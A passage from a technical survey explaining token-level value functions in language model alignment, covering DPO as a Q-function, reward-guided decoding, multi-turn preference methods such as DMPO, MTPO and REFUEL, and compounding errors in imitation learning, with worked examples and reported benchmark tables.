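with $V = 0$ after the end token. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, describe this as a classical result. Unlike the $V_\pi$ and $Q_\pi$ defined earlier, these values belong to the best policy and already include the KL penalty still to come.

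To get the probability of a whole response, multiply the token policies together. The exponents add up to $\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big)/\beta$. Since $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1})$, every $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first:

$$\prod_t \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - V(s_0))/\beta}$$

This is the whole-response optimum, provided that $e^{V(s_0)/\beta}$ equals the normalizing constant $Z(x)$. It does, because substituting the recursion into itself gives

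$$e^{V(s)/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

where $R$ is the total reward still to come, and at the prompt the right-hand side is the definition of $Z(x)$.

The sum over all responses, which is impossible to compute, is still there inside $V$, but a neural network can estimate it. The last formula is an average over texts that the reference model completes by itself, and Zhou and colleagues point out that learning such an average is ordinary supervised learning. The target stays fixed, whereas many reinforcement learning methods train a value network on its own changing predictions, which is often unstable.

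### A language model as a Q-function

A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, then exponentiates and normalizes these numbers to get probabilities. The optimal policy has the same form. Adding $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ to $Q$ turns the third equation into $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. A language model computes this at temperature $\beta$ if its logits are the Q-values. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward. This includes bad models, so how good a model is depends on which reward it is optimal for.

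For a model trained with DPO, taking the logarithm of the policy formula gives the answer:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage. When we sum over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel again, leaving the total reward minus $V(s_0)$. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels $V(s_0)$, just as it cancelled $\beta \log Z(x)$, and leaves the DPO loss. DPO on whole responses therefore fits an advantage for every token without token-level labels.

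The comparisons do not determine the token rewards. Suppose one scheme gives a point at the end of a correct solution, and another gives the point at the decisive step but takes it back if the solution then goes wrong. Both give every response the same total, so they predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent one member of each family of equivalent rewards. In a language model, switching between members of a family corresponds to adding a constant to all the logits in a state, which changes the Q-values but not the probabilities.

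Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of these token values in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, somebody had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to say the offer was $250,000 for a management position. The model's log-ratios changed mostly at the two errors. The evidence is a handful of chosen examples, so it shows that DPO can locate a mistake but not how often it does.

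A second test used beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. In theory, searching for a probable text under a DPO-trained model is the same as searching for a text with high reward plus estimated future value. With five beams, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-approved ones 10 to 15% more often than without search. With more beams, the summaries became far too long and the win rate dropped, a common sign of optimizing an imperfect reward too hard.

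### Rewards for single tokens

If each token has its own value, giving the learner token-level rewards should speed up training. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) prove that, in an idealized case, such rewards can greatly reduce the number of responses the learner must try. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner that sees only whole-response scores may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. With token rewards, it has to try at most $A^{\xi+1}$ if an expert model gives the best response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$.

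The proof works by pruning responses. Each token's reward is the logarithm of the expert's probability for it, which is never positive, so the running total can never rise. Once the total falls below $-\xi \log A$, no continuation can be the best response, and the learner can prune every response that begins this way. With a vocabulary of $A = 10$ tokens, responses of length 20 and $\xi = 2$, the learner needs at most 1,000 attempts instead of $10^{20}$.

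This overstates the practical advantage, because it assumes that someone supplies the token rewards and that the score of one response gives no information about any other. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* likewise concludes that learning from scores that arrive only at the end is hopeless without any structure, but shows that it becomes feasible if similar tokens lead to similar outcomes. A pretrained language model provides a great deal of structure, which is why REINFORCE can learn from final scores.

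In practice, Zhong and colleagues take their token rewards from a DPO-trained model. They pay its log-ratio after each token, add an ordinary reward model's score at the end, and train with PPO. To find out why this helped, they also moved the same rewards to later points in the response. The table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two chat benchmarks, adjusted for length and style respectively:

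| DPO reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Never (standard PPO) | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| All at the end | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| After each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| After each token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| After each token, with the total taken back at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |

In the last row, subtracting the DPO reward at the end gives each response the same total reward as the ordinary reward model would, yet almost all of the improvement remains. The gain therefore comes mainly from when the reward arrives. The token-level method also matched PPO with about an eighth of the data.

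This need not conflict with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that PPO did better the less it relied on its critic, because the two token-level signals come from different sources. PPO's critic has to learn its values during training, while the DPO model already contains information about tokens learned from human comparisons.

### How reward-guided decoding works

Reward-guided decoding applies the policy formula directly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule, in which the decoder adds a weighted score to the log-probability of each candidate token. The weight plays the part of $1/\beta$. Generating one token takes five steps:

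1. Run the reference model on the text so far and keep its $k$ most probable next tokens, often 10.
2. Append each candidate to the text in turn.
3. Score each of the resulting $k$ texts with a second network.
4. Multiply each score by $1/\beta$ and add it to the candidate's log-probability.
5. Exponentiate and normalize the results, then sample one token.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, estimate that scoring ten candidates per token adds about 47% to the computation when a small reward model guides a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With GPT-2 large, which is closer in size to its reward model, scoring adds 4.3 times the computation of the language model alone. Best-of-10 sampling adds nine times the language model's computation in either case.

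According to the recursion, the score in step 3 should be $V(s')$. An early method called ARGS instead used an ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons of finished responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that such a model may give unfinished texts any scores. Its training loss depends only on the scores of finished responses, so changing an unfinished text's score doesn't affect the loss. For example, a reward model could fit the human comparisons perfectly and give every unfinished text a score of zero. The guidance would then have no effect until the last token.

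Real networks generalize from finished texts to unfinished ones, but not reliably. ARGS raised the average reward on Reddit summaries from −0.11 to 1.57. But in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it lowered the average reward of a small Qwen3 model's answers to general instructions from 1.81 to −9.57.

### A two-token example

A natural fix is to train the scorer on prefixes. In controlled decoding, the reference model finishes many partial texts, the reward model scores the completed texts, and a network learns to predict the average final score from the partial text. This gives every prefix a definite value, but that value assumes the reference model writes the rest without guidance from the scorer.

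Suppose $\beta = 0.25$ and a response has two tokens. The reference model starts with A or B with equal probability. After A, it earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. After B, it always earns 0.5.

The exact values are

$$V(A) = 0.25 \ln(0.1\, e^{4} + 0.9) \approx 0.46, \qquad V(B) = 0.5$$

The reference model gives the two tokens equal probability, so the optimal policy picks them in proportion to $e^{V/\beta}$. This is 6.36 for A and 7.39 for B, so it picks A about 46% of the time. A scorer that uses the reference model's average assigns A a value of only 0.1. The weights are then $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$ and 7.39, and guided decoding picks A about 17% of the time.

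The average is too low because it is calculated as if the second token were unguided. After choosing A, the optimal policy reaches the good ending 86% of the time. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.40 for this guidance lowers the value of A from 0.86 to 0.46. Guidance by averages also steers the second token correctly, but it chooses A too rarely. Its expected reward is 0.56, compared with 0.67 for the optimal policy. After the KL penalty, these fall to 0.43 and 0.48.

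The error grows as $\beta$ falls. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy picks A 94% of the time, while the average-based decoder picks it 2% of the time. Zhou and colleagues use a similar tree to prove that controlled decoding can settle on the wrong branch as $\beta$ approaches zero. When $\beta$ is large, the two scores nearly agree because the strong penalty keeps the optimal policy's endings close to the reference model's.

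### Better estimates of a token's value

Zhou and colleagues keep the reference model's continuations but learn the whole distribution of final rewards instead of their average. From that distribution they can compute the exact $V$ for any $\beta$. When every reward is 0 or 1, as in maths problems, the distribution is given by a success probability $p$, and $V = \beta \log(p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p)$. They also generate the beginning of each training text with the guided model and the rest with the reference model, because a scorer trained only on the reference model's own texts may be inaccurate on those that guided decoding produces.

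They used a scorer with 1 billion parameters to guide two Llama models with 8 billion. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, with the KL divergence from the unguided model in brackets:

| | Unguided | Controlled decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.39) | 78.4 (2.65) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.43) | 85.1 (3.67) |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.27) | 27.1 (7.14) |
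| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.69) |

The exact formula scores only 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than the average, but it changes the model at most half as much. The same small scorer also raised the MATH score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 60.6% to 63.1%.

Their strongest evidence for token values comes from a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead away from a central node, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal. The only real decision is the first step. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model to choose that step at random and follow the path to its end, so with five paths it succeeds a fifth of the time. REINFORCE did not improve on this, and DPO reduced accuracy to zero. Guiding the same model with learned values raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Controlled decoding did about as well as the exact formula, so the puzzle supports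 token values in general, not one estimator over another.

Rashid and colleagues replace the reference model's average with the score of a reward model trained on prefixes of the responses in human comparisons. They assume that the beginning of the preferred response is better than the beginning of the rejected one. With enough data, the scores predict which prefix belongs to the response that people preferred. On Reddit summaries, this method raised the average reward to 2.36, above ARGS (1.57) and controlled decoding (0.32) and close to PPO (2.41). On a dialogue dataset it reached −0.88, only slightly ahead of ARGS (−0.97) and below best-of-10 (0.17). Rashid and colleagues also prove that the resulting decoder does not match the whole-response optimum for any single reward, because each prefix length has its own objective.

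*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a prefix by its best possible completion. In the two-token example, this score gives A a value of 1, and decoding with it picks A 88% of the time. The score errs in the opposite direction from the average because it ignores how unlikely the good ending is under the reference model.

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) scores finished responses instead of prefixes. For each candidate token, an already aligned model, for instance one trained with DPO, completes the response, and an ordinary reward model scores the result. The paper reports up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding and a GPT-4 win-or-tie rate of up to 67%. The aligned model's endings are closer to what a guided model would write, but the method does not recover the exact optimum. Suppose the aligned model in the two-token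 example is already optimal for $\beta = 0.25$. It produces the good ending after A 86% of the time, so A scores 0.86. The method then applies this score to the aligned model's probabilities, which already favour high reward. With the same strength of guidance, it picks A 78% of the time instead of 46%.

The lookahead takes a lot of compute, and its results vary between studies. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the small Qwen3 model, Transfer $Q^*$ lowered the reward on general instructions from 1.81 to −2.94. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) later extended the idea to several aligned models, picking the model with the highest estimated Q-value for each token. It reports up to 1.56 times the average reward of the best earlier decoding method.

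### Steering only some tokens

Steering every token would be best if the values were exact, but errors in estimated values can build up. The proof that token policies multiply to the whole-response optimum relied on each $V$ cancelling. If the estimate for a text does not agree with the estimates for its continuations, that step leaves an extra factor. A factor of 1.02 at each of 500 tokens would distort the probability of a response about 20,000-fold. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that seemingly harmless errors can ruin long generations in this way. It proposes letting the decoder delete tokens and try again, which keeps quality from declining with length for a broad class of errors. This remedy requires that actions can be undone without penalty.

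Several methods from 2026 intervene less often. Hu and colleagues steer a token only if the model is uncertain about it, as measured by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. This rule worked better than steering random tokens, early tokens or tokens chosen by attention patterns. For nearly every model they tested, scores peaked when they steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering more either didn't help or lowered scores. In most settings, steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 sampling with roughly a quarter of the computation.

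Part of their improvement comes from the scorer. The usual method trains the score of every prefix to match the final reward of its response. Hu and colleagues train only the average score over all prefixes of a response to match that reward. For the small Qwen3 model, with every token steered, the usual method raised the reward on general instructions from 1.81 to 3.13, and theirs raised it to 5.53. This is surprising because matching an average does not determine the individual scores, whereas the usual method would learn the correct average reward of each prefix with enough data. A scorer can evidently be useful for steering without being an accurate value function.

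These figures need some caution because the reward model that judged the answers belongs to the same series as the one used to train the scorer, so the two may share biases. However, Hu and colleagues repeated representative comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and found the same relative trends. They also acknowledge that uncertain tokens are not always important, and that tokens predicted with high confidence can have large consequences.

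Exponential weights can magnify errors in the scores, so *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses the scores only as a filter and samples from the tokens whose value exceeds a threshold. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the reward model's gradients to choose a few extra tokens and inserts them at a small number of positions to steer the text towards higher reward.

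### What the argument assumes about transitions and state

The recursion itself also works with random transitions if $Q(s,a)$ uses the average of $V(s')$ over the possible next states. Four other steps need transitions to be certain:

- **Computing $V$ from the reference model's final rewards.** With random transitions, the formula treats good luck as something the policy could have chosen.
- **Multiplying token policies to get the whole-response optimum.** The values cancel only if the state that follows is the one $Q$ assumed.
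- **Reading token advantages from a DPO-trained model.** Zhong and colleagues' derivation contains an extra term, the sum of the differences between the expected value of the next state and its actual value. This term is zero when transitions are certain. The two responses must also start from the same state, or their starting values do not cancel.
- **Scoring an action by the text it produces.** A decoder can append a candidate token and look at the result before committing to it. A web agent cannot see the page that a click will bring up without clicking or predicting it.

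The state must also contain enough of the past. $V$ assigns one number to each state, so every history that leads to a state must have the same expected future reward. The full text meets this condition. The soup-cooking robot's camera image does not, because it looks the same whether or not the pot has been salted, so the single Q-value for "add salt" must be wrong for at least one of the two pots. A shorter state is sufficient if it determines both the future rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. But a reward model's score for a finished response may depend on any word in it, so in language model decoding only the full text is guaranteed to be sufficient.

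## The view that interaction with an environment changes the problem

In a conversation or a tool-using task, a user or program replies to each of the model's turns, and the model has to continue from that reply. Researchers who train models for such tasks argue that methods built for single responses lose their guarantees in this setting. The derivation of DPO no longer holds when the replies are random, and a model trained on someone else's conversations encounters unfamiliar situations when it continues its own.

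A long transcript alone does not cause these problems. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests with a fixed transcript from interactive tasks, in which the next input depends on the model's last response. It puts most of the MT-Bench family, a popular group of multi-turn benchmarks, in the first category. A clarifying question does not help in such a test because the user's next message is already written.

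### Why the terms in DPO stop cancelling

DPO avoids computing the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Suppose we apply its formula to each turn of a conversation, where an action $a_t$ is now a whole message or tool call. Every state has its own normalizer, so the total reward is

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \beta \sum_t \log Z(s_t)$$

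Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that DPO does not suit multi-turn tasks. Two conversations with the same opening soon reach different states and may run for different numbers of turns, so subtracting one's total reward from the other's leaves a mixture of normalizers that nobody can compute.

This version treats each turn as a separate one-step problem. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, instead use value functions that include the future, as in the token-level view. For a conversation of $H$ turns with one reward $R$ at the end, they get

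$$R = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\big)$$

DPO computes the first sum, and $V(s_1)$ cancels between conversations with the same opening. The last sum measures how much better or worse each reply from the environment was than the average reply. DPO leaves this sum out, even though it differs between conversations.

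For example, suppose a web agent can buy a ticket now, which is worth 2 points, or wait for a sale. Waiting is worth 10 points if the sale happens, which has a 40% chance, and nothing otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 4 points on average, so with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that picks each option half the time, the optimal policy waits 88% of the time.

Now people compare finished attempts, one of each kind. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they almost always prefer waiting if the sale happened and prefer it 12% of the time if it did not, for an average of 47%. The DPO loss depends only on the agent's choices, which are the same whether or not the sale happened, so it trains the agent to wait 47% of the time. A reward model given the outcomes would learn the scores 10, 0 and 2, and reinforcement learning would average them correctly. The equivalence between DPO and reward modelling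 therefore fails here even with unlimited data.

The error depends on how much the replies matter. If all the points in the example were a tenth as large, the optimal policy and the DPO policy would both wait about 55% of the time. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the replies' effects. A few unpredictable replies with small effects therefore cause little error.

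### DMPO: one normalizer for the whole task

Shi and colleagues change what the KL penalty constrains. Ordinary DPO keeps the policy's choices in each state close to those of the reference model. Their method, DMPO, constrains the state-action occupancy $d_\pi(s,a)$, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. The objective is

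$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}[r(s,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_{\text{ref}})$$

Its ideal solution is $d^*(s,a) = d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}/Z$, with a single $Z$ for all states. A longer conversation still contains more copies of $\log Z$, so DMPO divides each conversation's total by its discounted length. Both sides then contain exactly one copy, which cancels. For a preferred trajectory $w$ and a rejected one $l$, with steps counted from zero, the loss is

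$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \phi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \phi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right)$$

where $\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})/(1-\gamma^T)$. Early actions get more weight because they affect how often the agent reaches every later state. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14.

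The weak point is that the ideal solution may require the agent to visit lucky states more often than the environment allows. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is generally only an approximation. In the ticket example, the only decision comes first and has weight 1, so DMPO gives the same wrong answer as DPO.

They tested it on online shopping (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks described in text (ALFWorld). Expert trajectories served as the preferred ones and the model's own attempts, including repetitive or meaningless ones, as the rejected ones. The table gives average rewards between 0 and 1 for two models with 7 billion parameters:

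| Task | Llama 2, DPO | Llama 2, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.025, and the largest difference between them favored DPO. A stronger result is that, on ScienceWorld, DPO got rapidly worse as the rejected attempts got longer, while DMPO was largely unaffected. With the noisy attempts filtered out, Llama 2 with DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 0.685 for an iterated form of DPO. On WebShop, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.701 and 0.698.

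### MTPO: preferences between whole conversations

Lang and colleagues drop the hidden reward and train directly on which of two complete conversations a judge prefers. Their target is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \Pr(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model. In practice, each policy also receives a KL penalty of strength $\alpha$ for moving away from the reference policy.

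The algorithm, MTPO, finds the equilibrium by self-play. It defines $Q(s,a)$ as the probability that a conversation continuing from this point will beat a fresh conversation by the current policy, minus the KL penalties still to come. The average covers the user's random replies. Each round then updates the policy in every state, with step size $\eta$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$$

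Lang and colleagues prove that with exact values and a suitable step size, the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. This guarantee holds even when replies are random. However, MTPO's objective is not average reward. In the ticket example, people prefer the waiting attempt only 47% of the time, so MTPO would lean slightly towards buying now, which is correct under its objective.

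For the main experiment, a small model played a teacher and another played a student with a preferred way of learning. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and also judged the results. The single-turn baseline learned from comparisons of two possible replies at one point in the lesson, rated by their likely effect on the whole conversation. MTPO appears here in a variant that mixes the current policy with the reference policy during self-play:

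| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn reward model beats single-turn | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO beats single-turn reward model | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO beats multi-turn reward model | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Judging whole conversations improved results even with an ordinary reward model, and self-play improved them further. Gemini provided both the training preferences and the evaluations, so the results measure how well each method learned Gemini's preferences about teaching.

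In a second task, a simulated car dealer tried to get a high price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the actual price scored 58.4, and MTPO, trained only on preferences computed from the price, scored 57.1. When each method relied on a model learned from preference data, MTPO scored 58.6 and ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model scored 53.2.

### REFUEL: two futures from the same point

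The usual shortcut for conversations is to treat everything before the last turn as a long prompt and train the model only on the last response. The earlier turns then come from a dataset that another model wrote. In use, the model continues its own earlier turns, which may look quite different. This mismatch is called covariate shift.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, address it with a method called REFUEL. One round works as follows:

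1. The current model talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. From that state $s$, it writes two different responses, $y$ and $y'$.
3. It continues both conversations to the end, and a reward model gives them scores $R$ and $R'$.
4. Training minimizes

$$\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right] - [R - R']\right)^2$$

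The two responses share a state, so the state's normalizer cancels, just as in single-response DPO. The scores depend on the user's random replies, but squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average, so the randomness averages out. In the ticket example, the difference $R - R'$ is 8 with a sale and −2 without one. Its average is 2, which leads to the optimal policy. The method needs numerical scores and the ability to return to the same point twice, which is easy with a simulated user and usually impossible with a real one.

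Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the user. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original. REBEL is the single-turn method whose squared loss REFUEL extends:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn, dataset only | 51.2% | 46.8% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 46.8% |
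| DPO, last turn, own history | 56.8% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| DPO, all turns, dataset history | 57.4% | 54.6% | 51.6% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| REBEL, all turns, dataset history | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |

REFUEL and the REBEL version in the table differ mainly in whose conversation history they train on. REFUEL is behind on the first turn and about 5 points ahead on average over the last three, as expected under covariate shift. With 500 test conversations, each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so any single figure is weak evidence. The trained 8-billion-parameter model also beat the much larger one on turns four and five, although the larger one was better on average.

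### Preference training since 2024

The three experiments used simulated users or environments and models of at most 8 billion parameters. They support the theory but provide little evidence of how much current agents would gain.

Newer work has not settled on any of the three repairs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) starts from DPO on pairs of whole trajectories, because rewards for individual steps are hard to define. It acknowledges that every action then gets the same supervision, whatever it contributed. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found the same difficulty throughout. A single signal at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers construct signals for individual steps. The clearest 2026 tests of REFUEL's other idea, training on the model's own history, come from imitation learning.

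### Compounding errors

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to predict an expert's action in each state that the expert visited. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If mistakes are independent, about 60% of 50-step runs ($0.99^{50}$) contain none. After a mistake, the model may be in a state that the expert never visited. It has no training examples for that state, so further mistakes are more likely.

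Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classical bound for this problem. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the expert's states, then over $T$ steps

$$\text{extra cost} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps. With 50 steps and a 1% chance of error at each, the bound is 25 spoiled steps out of 50, whereas isolated mistakes would spoil 0.5 on average. In some tasks, the number of spoiled steps does grow this fast.

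The copy's excess cost grows only linearly with the horizon $T$, as $uT\varepsilon$, if the copy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself and the expert could recover from any mistake at an added cost of at most $u$. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to train the copy on those states. The copy acts, the expert gives the right action for every state the copy reaches, and the copy retrains on all labels collected so far.

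### When the horizon drops out of the bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain cloning can do much better than the classical bound suggests. They analyse the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for next-token prediction. For a deterministic expert and $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{lost reward} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

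where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can represent. The horizon does not appear.

The proof looks at whole trajectories instead of single steps. The expert and the copy pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at any point in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. If that chance is low on the expert's demonstrations, it is also low on the copy's own runs. The classical bound remains true, but it takes the error per step as given. The new analysis also accounts for the additional information in longer demonstrations, which can lower that error.

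The result depends on several conditions:

- **The learner can represent the expert.** If it cannot, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that performance under this loss again gets worse with length.
- **Total reward does not grow with the horizon**, as when a task earns one point for success. If every step can earn a point, the loss grows linearly for a deterministic expert. For an expert that acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow quadratically.
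- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step**, as a transformer does.

Under these conditions, DAgger cannot improve on cloning in general. Foster and colleagues also trained models to imitate a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, and found that longer tasks did not increase the loss. The results of their simplified tests on language generation were more mixed but mostly consistent with this finding.

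A small language model copying a larger one may well fail the first condition. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter teacher to train smaller models to fix software bugs. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acted, with the teacher acting less often over time, and the teacher labelled every state. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% and the 8-billion-parameter one 29.8%. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 points above the best alternative, on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities.

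In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) varied separately whether the student or the teacher produced the history and which of them produced the action. They trained three models on four kinds of task, and each model's teacher was a copy of itself with extra guidance. Student histories with teacher actions gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 settings. Between 83% and 85% of the examples with student histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with 14% to 19% of those with teacher histories, so student histories gave the student many more corrections to learn from. Yet using them changed the success rate by between −0.6 and +3.9 points. Cloning the teacher's complete trajectories had already raised one model from 17% to 82% on a question-answering task with tools. Covariate shift occurs in these tasks, but most of the benefit came from having good demonstrations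 at all.

Correcting every step also has drawbacks. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that many actions can be judged right or wrong only later, and that DAgger relies on a teacher who may be mistaken. In its method, the teacher finds the errors after seeing the whole trajectory. The 2026 results show that step-by-step labels can still help, at least when the teacher is much better than the student.

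### Deterministic sandboxes

Some doubt that interaction changes the mathematics, because many agents work in environments with no randomness. A code interpreter, for example, returns the same output whenever it is given the same program and files. The agent can append that output to its context, so its actions determine the entire transcript. Each action has only one possible reply, so the luck term is zero, as it is between tokens.

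Xiong and colleagues used this to train maths agents that write and run Python code. Their loss adds up the log-ratios of the agent's own messages and leaves out the interpreter's output, because the agent should not learn to produce it. After several rounds of sampling and training that checked only the final answer, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 83.9% of GSM8K problems, up from 77.5%, and 51.2% of MATH problems, up from 46.1%. A newer 9-billion-parameter version gained 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH.

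The argument holds if the history fully determines each reply and both attempts start from the same saved environment. The agent's state must also include everything that affects later replies and rewards. A coding sandbox can meet these conditions, but a test that sometimes times out violates them. A live website, a human user or a language model playing the user usually does not meet them. For such cases, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the luck term and using it to correct the DPO loss. This removes much of DPO's advantage in simplicity over reinforcement learning.

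Covariate shift can persist even when the user's side of the conversation is deterministic. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues fixed all the user's questions in advance, so they did not depend on the model or on chance. On UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning conversations, REFUEL beat the original model 79.6% of the time. REBEL beat it 34.4% of the time when trained on all turns with histories from the dataset, and 73.4% when trained only on the last turn but with the model's own history.

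## The view that a compact state should replace the full history

The three views so far all use the full record of past tokens, actions and replies as the state. This state is Markov, but it grows at every step, and two attempts that differ in one early action never share a state again. Yuan and Xie (2026) argue in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* that this choice limits reinforcement learning on language models. They start from evidence that such training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, whereas game-playing systems such as AlphaZero discovered strategies that were absent from their initial programming.

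A Go program can choose its move from the current board. Yuan and Xie give language models the same kind of input. After each action, a transition function computes a new state from the old one and the action, and the language model receives only that new state. The transition function can be the environment itself, a set of rules or a trained model.

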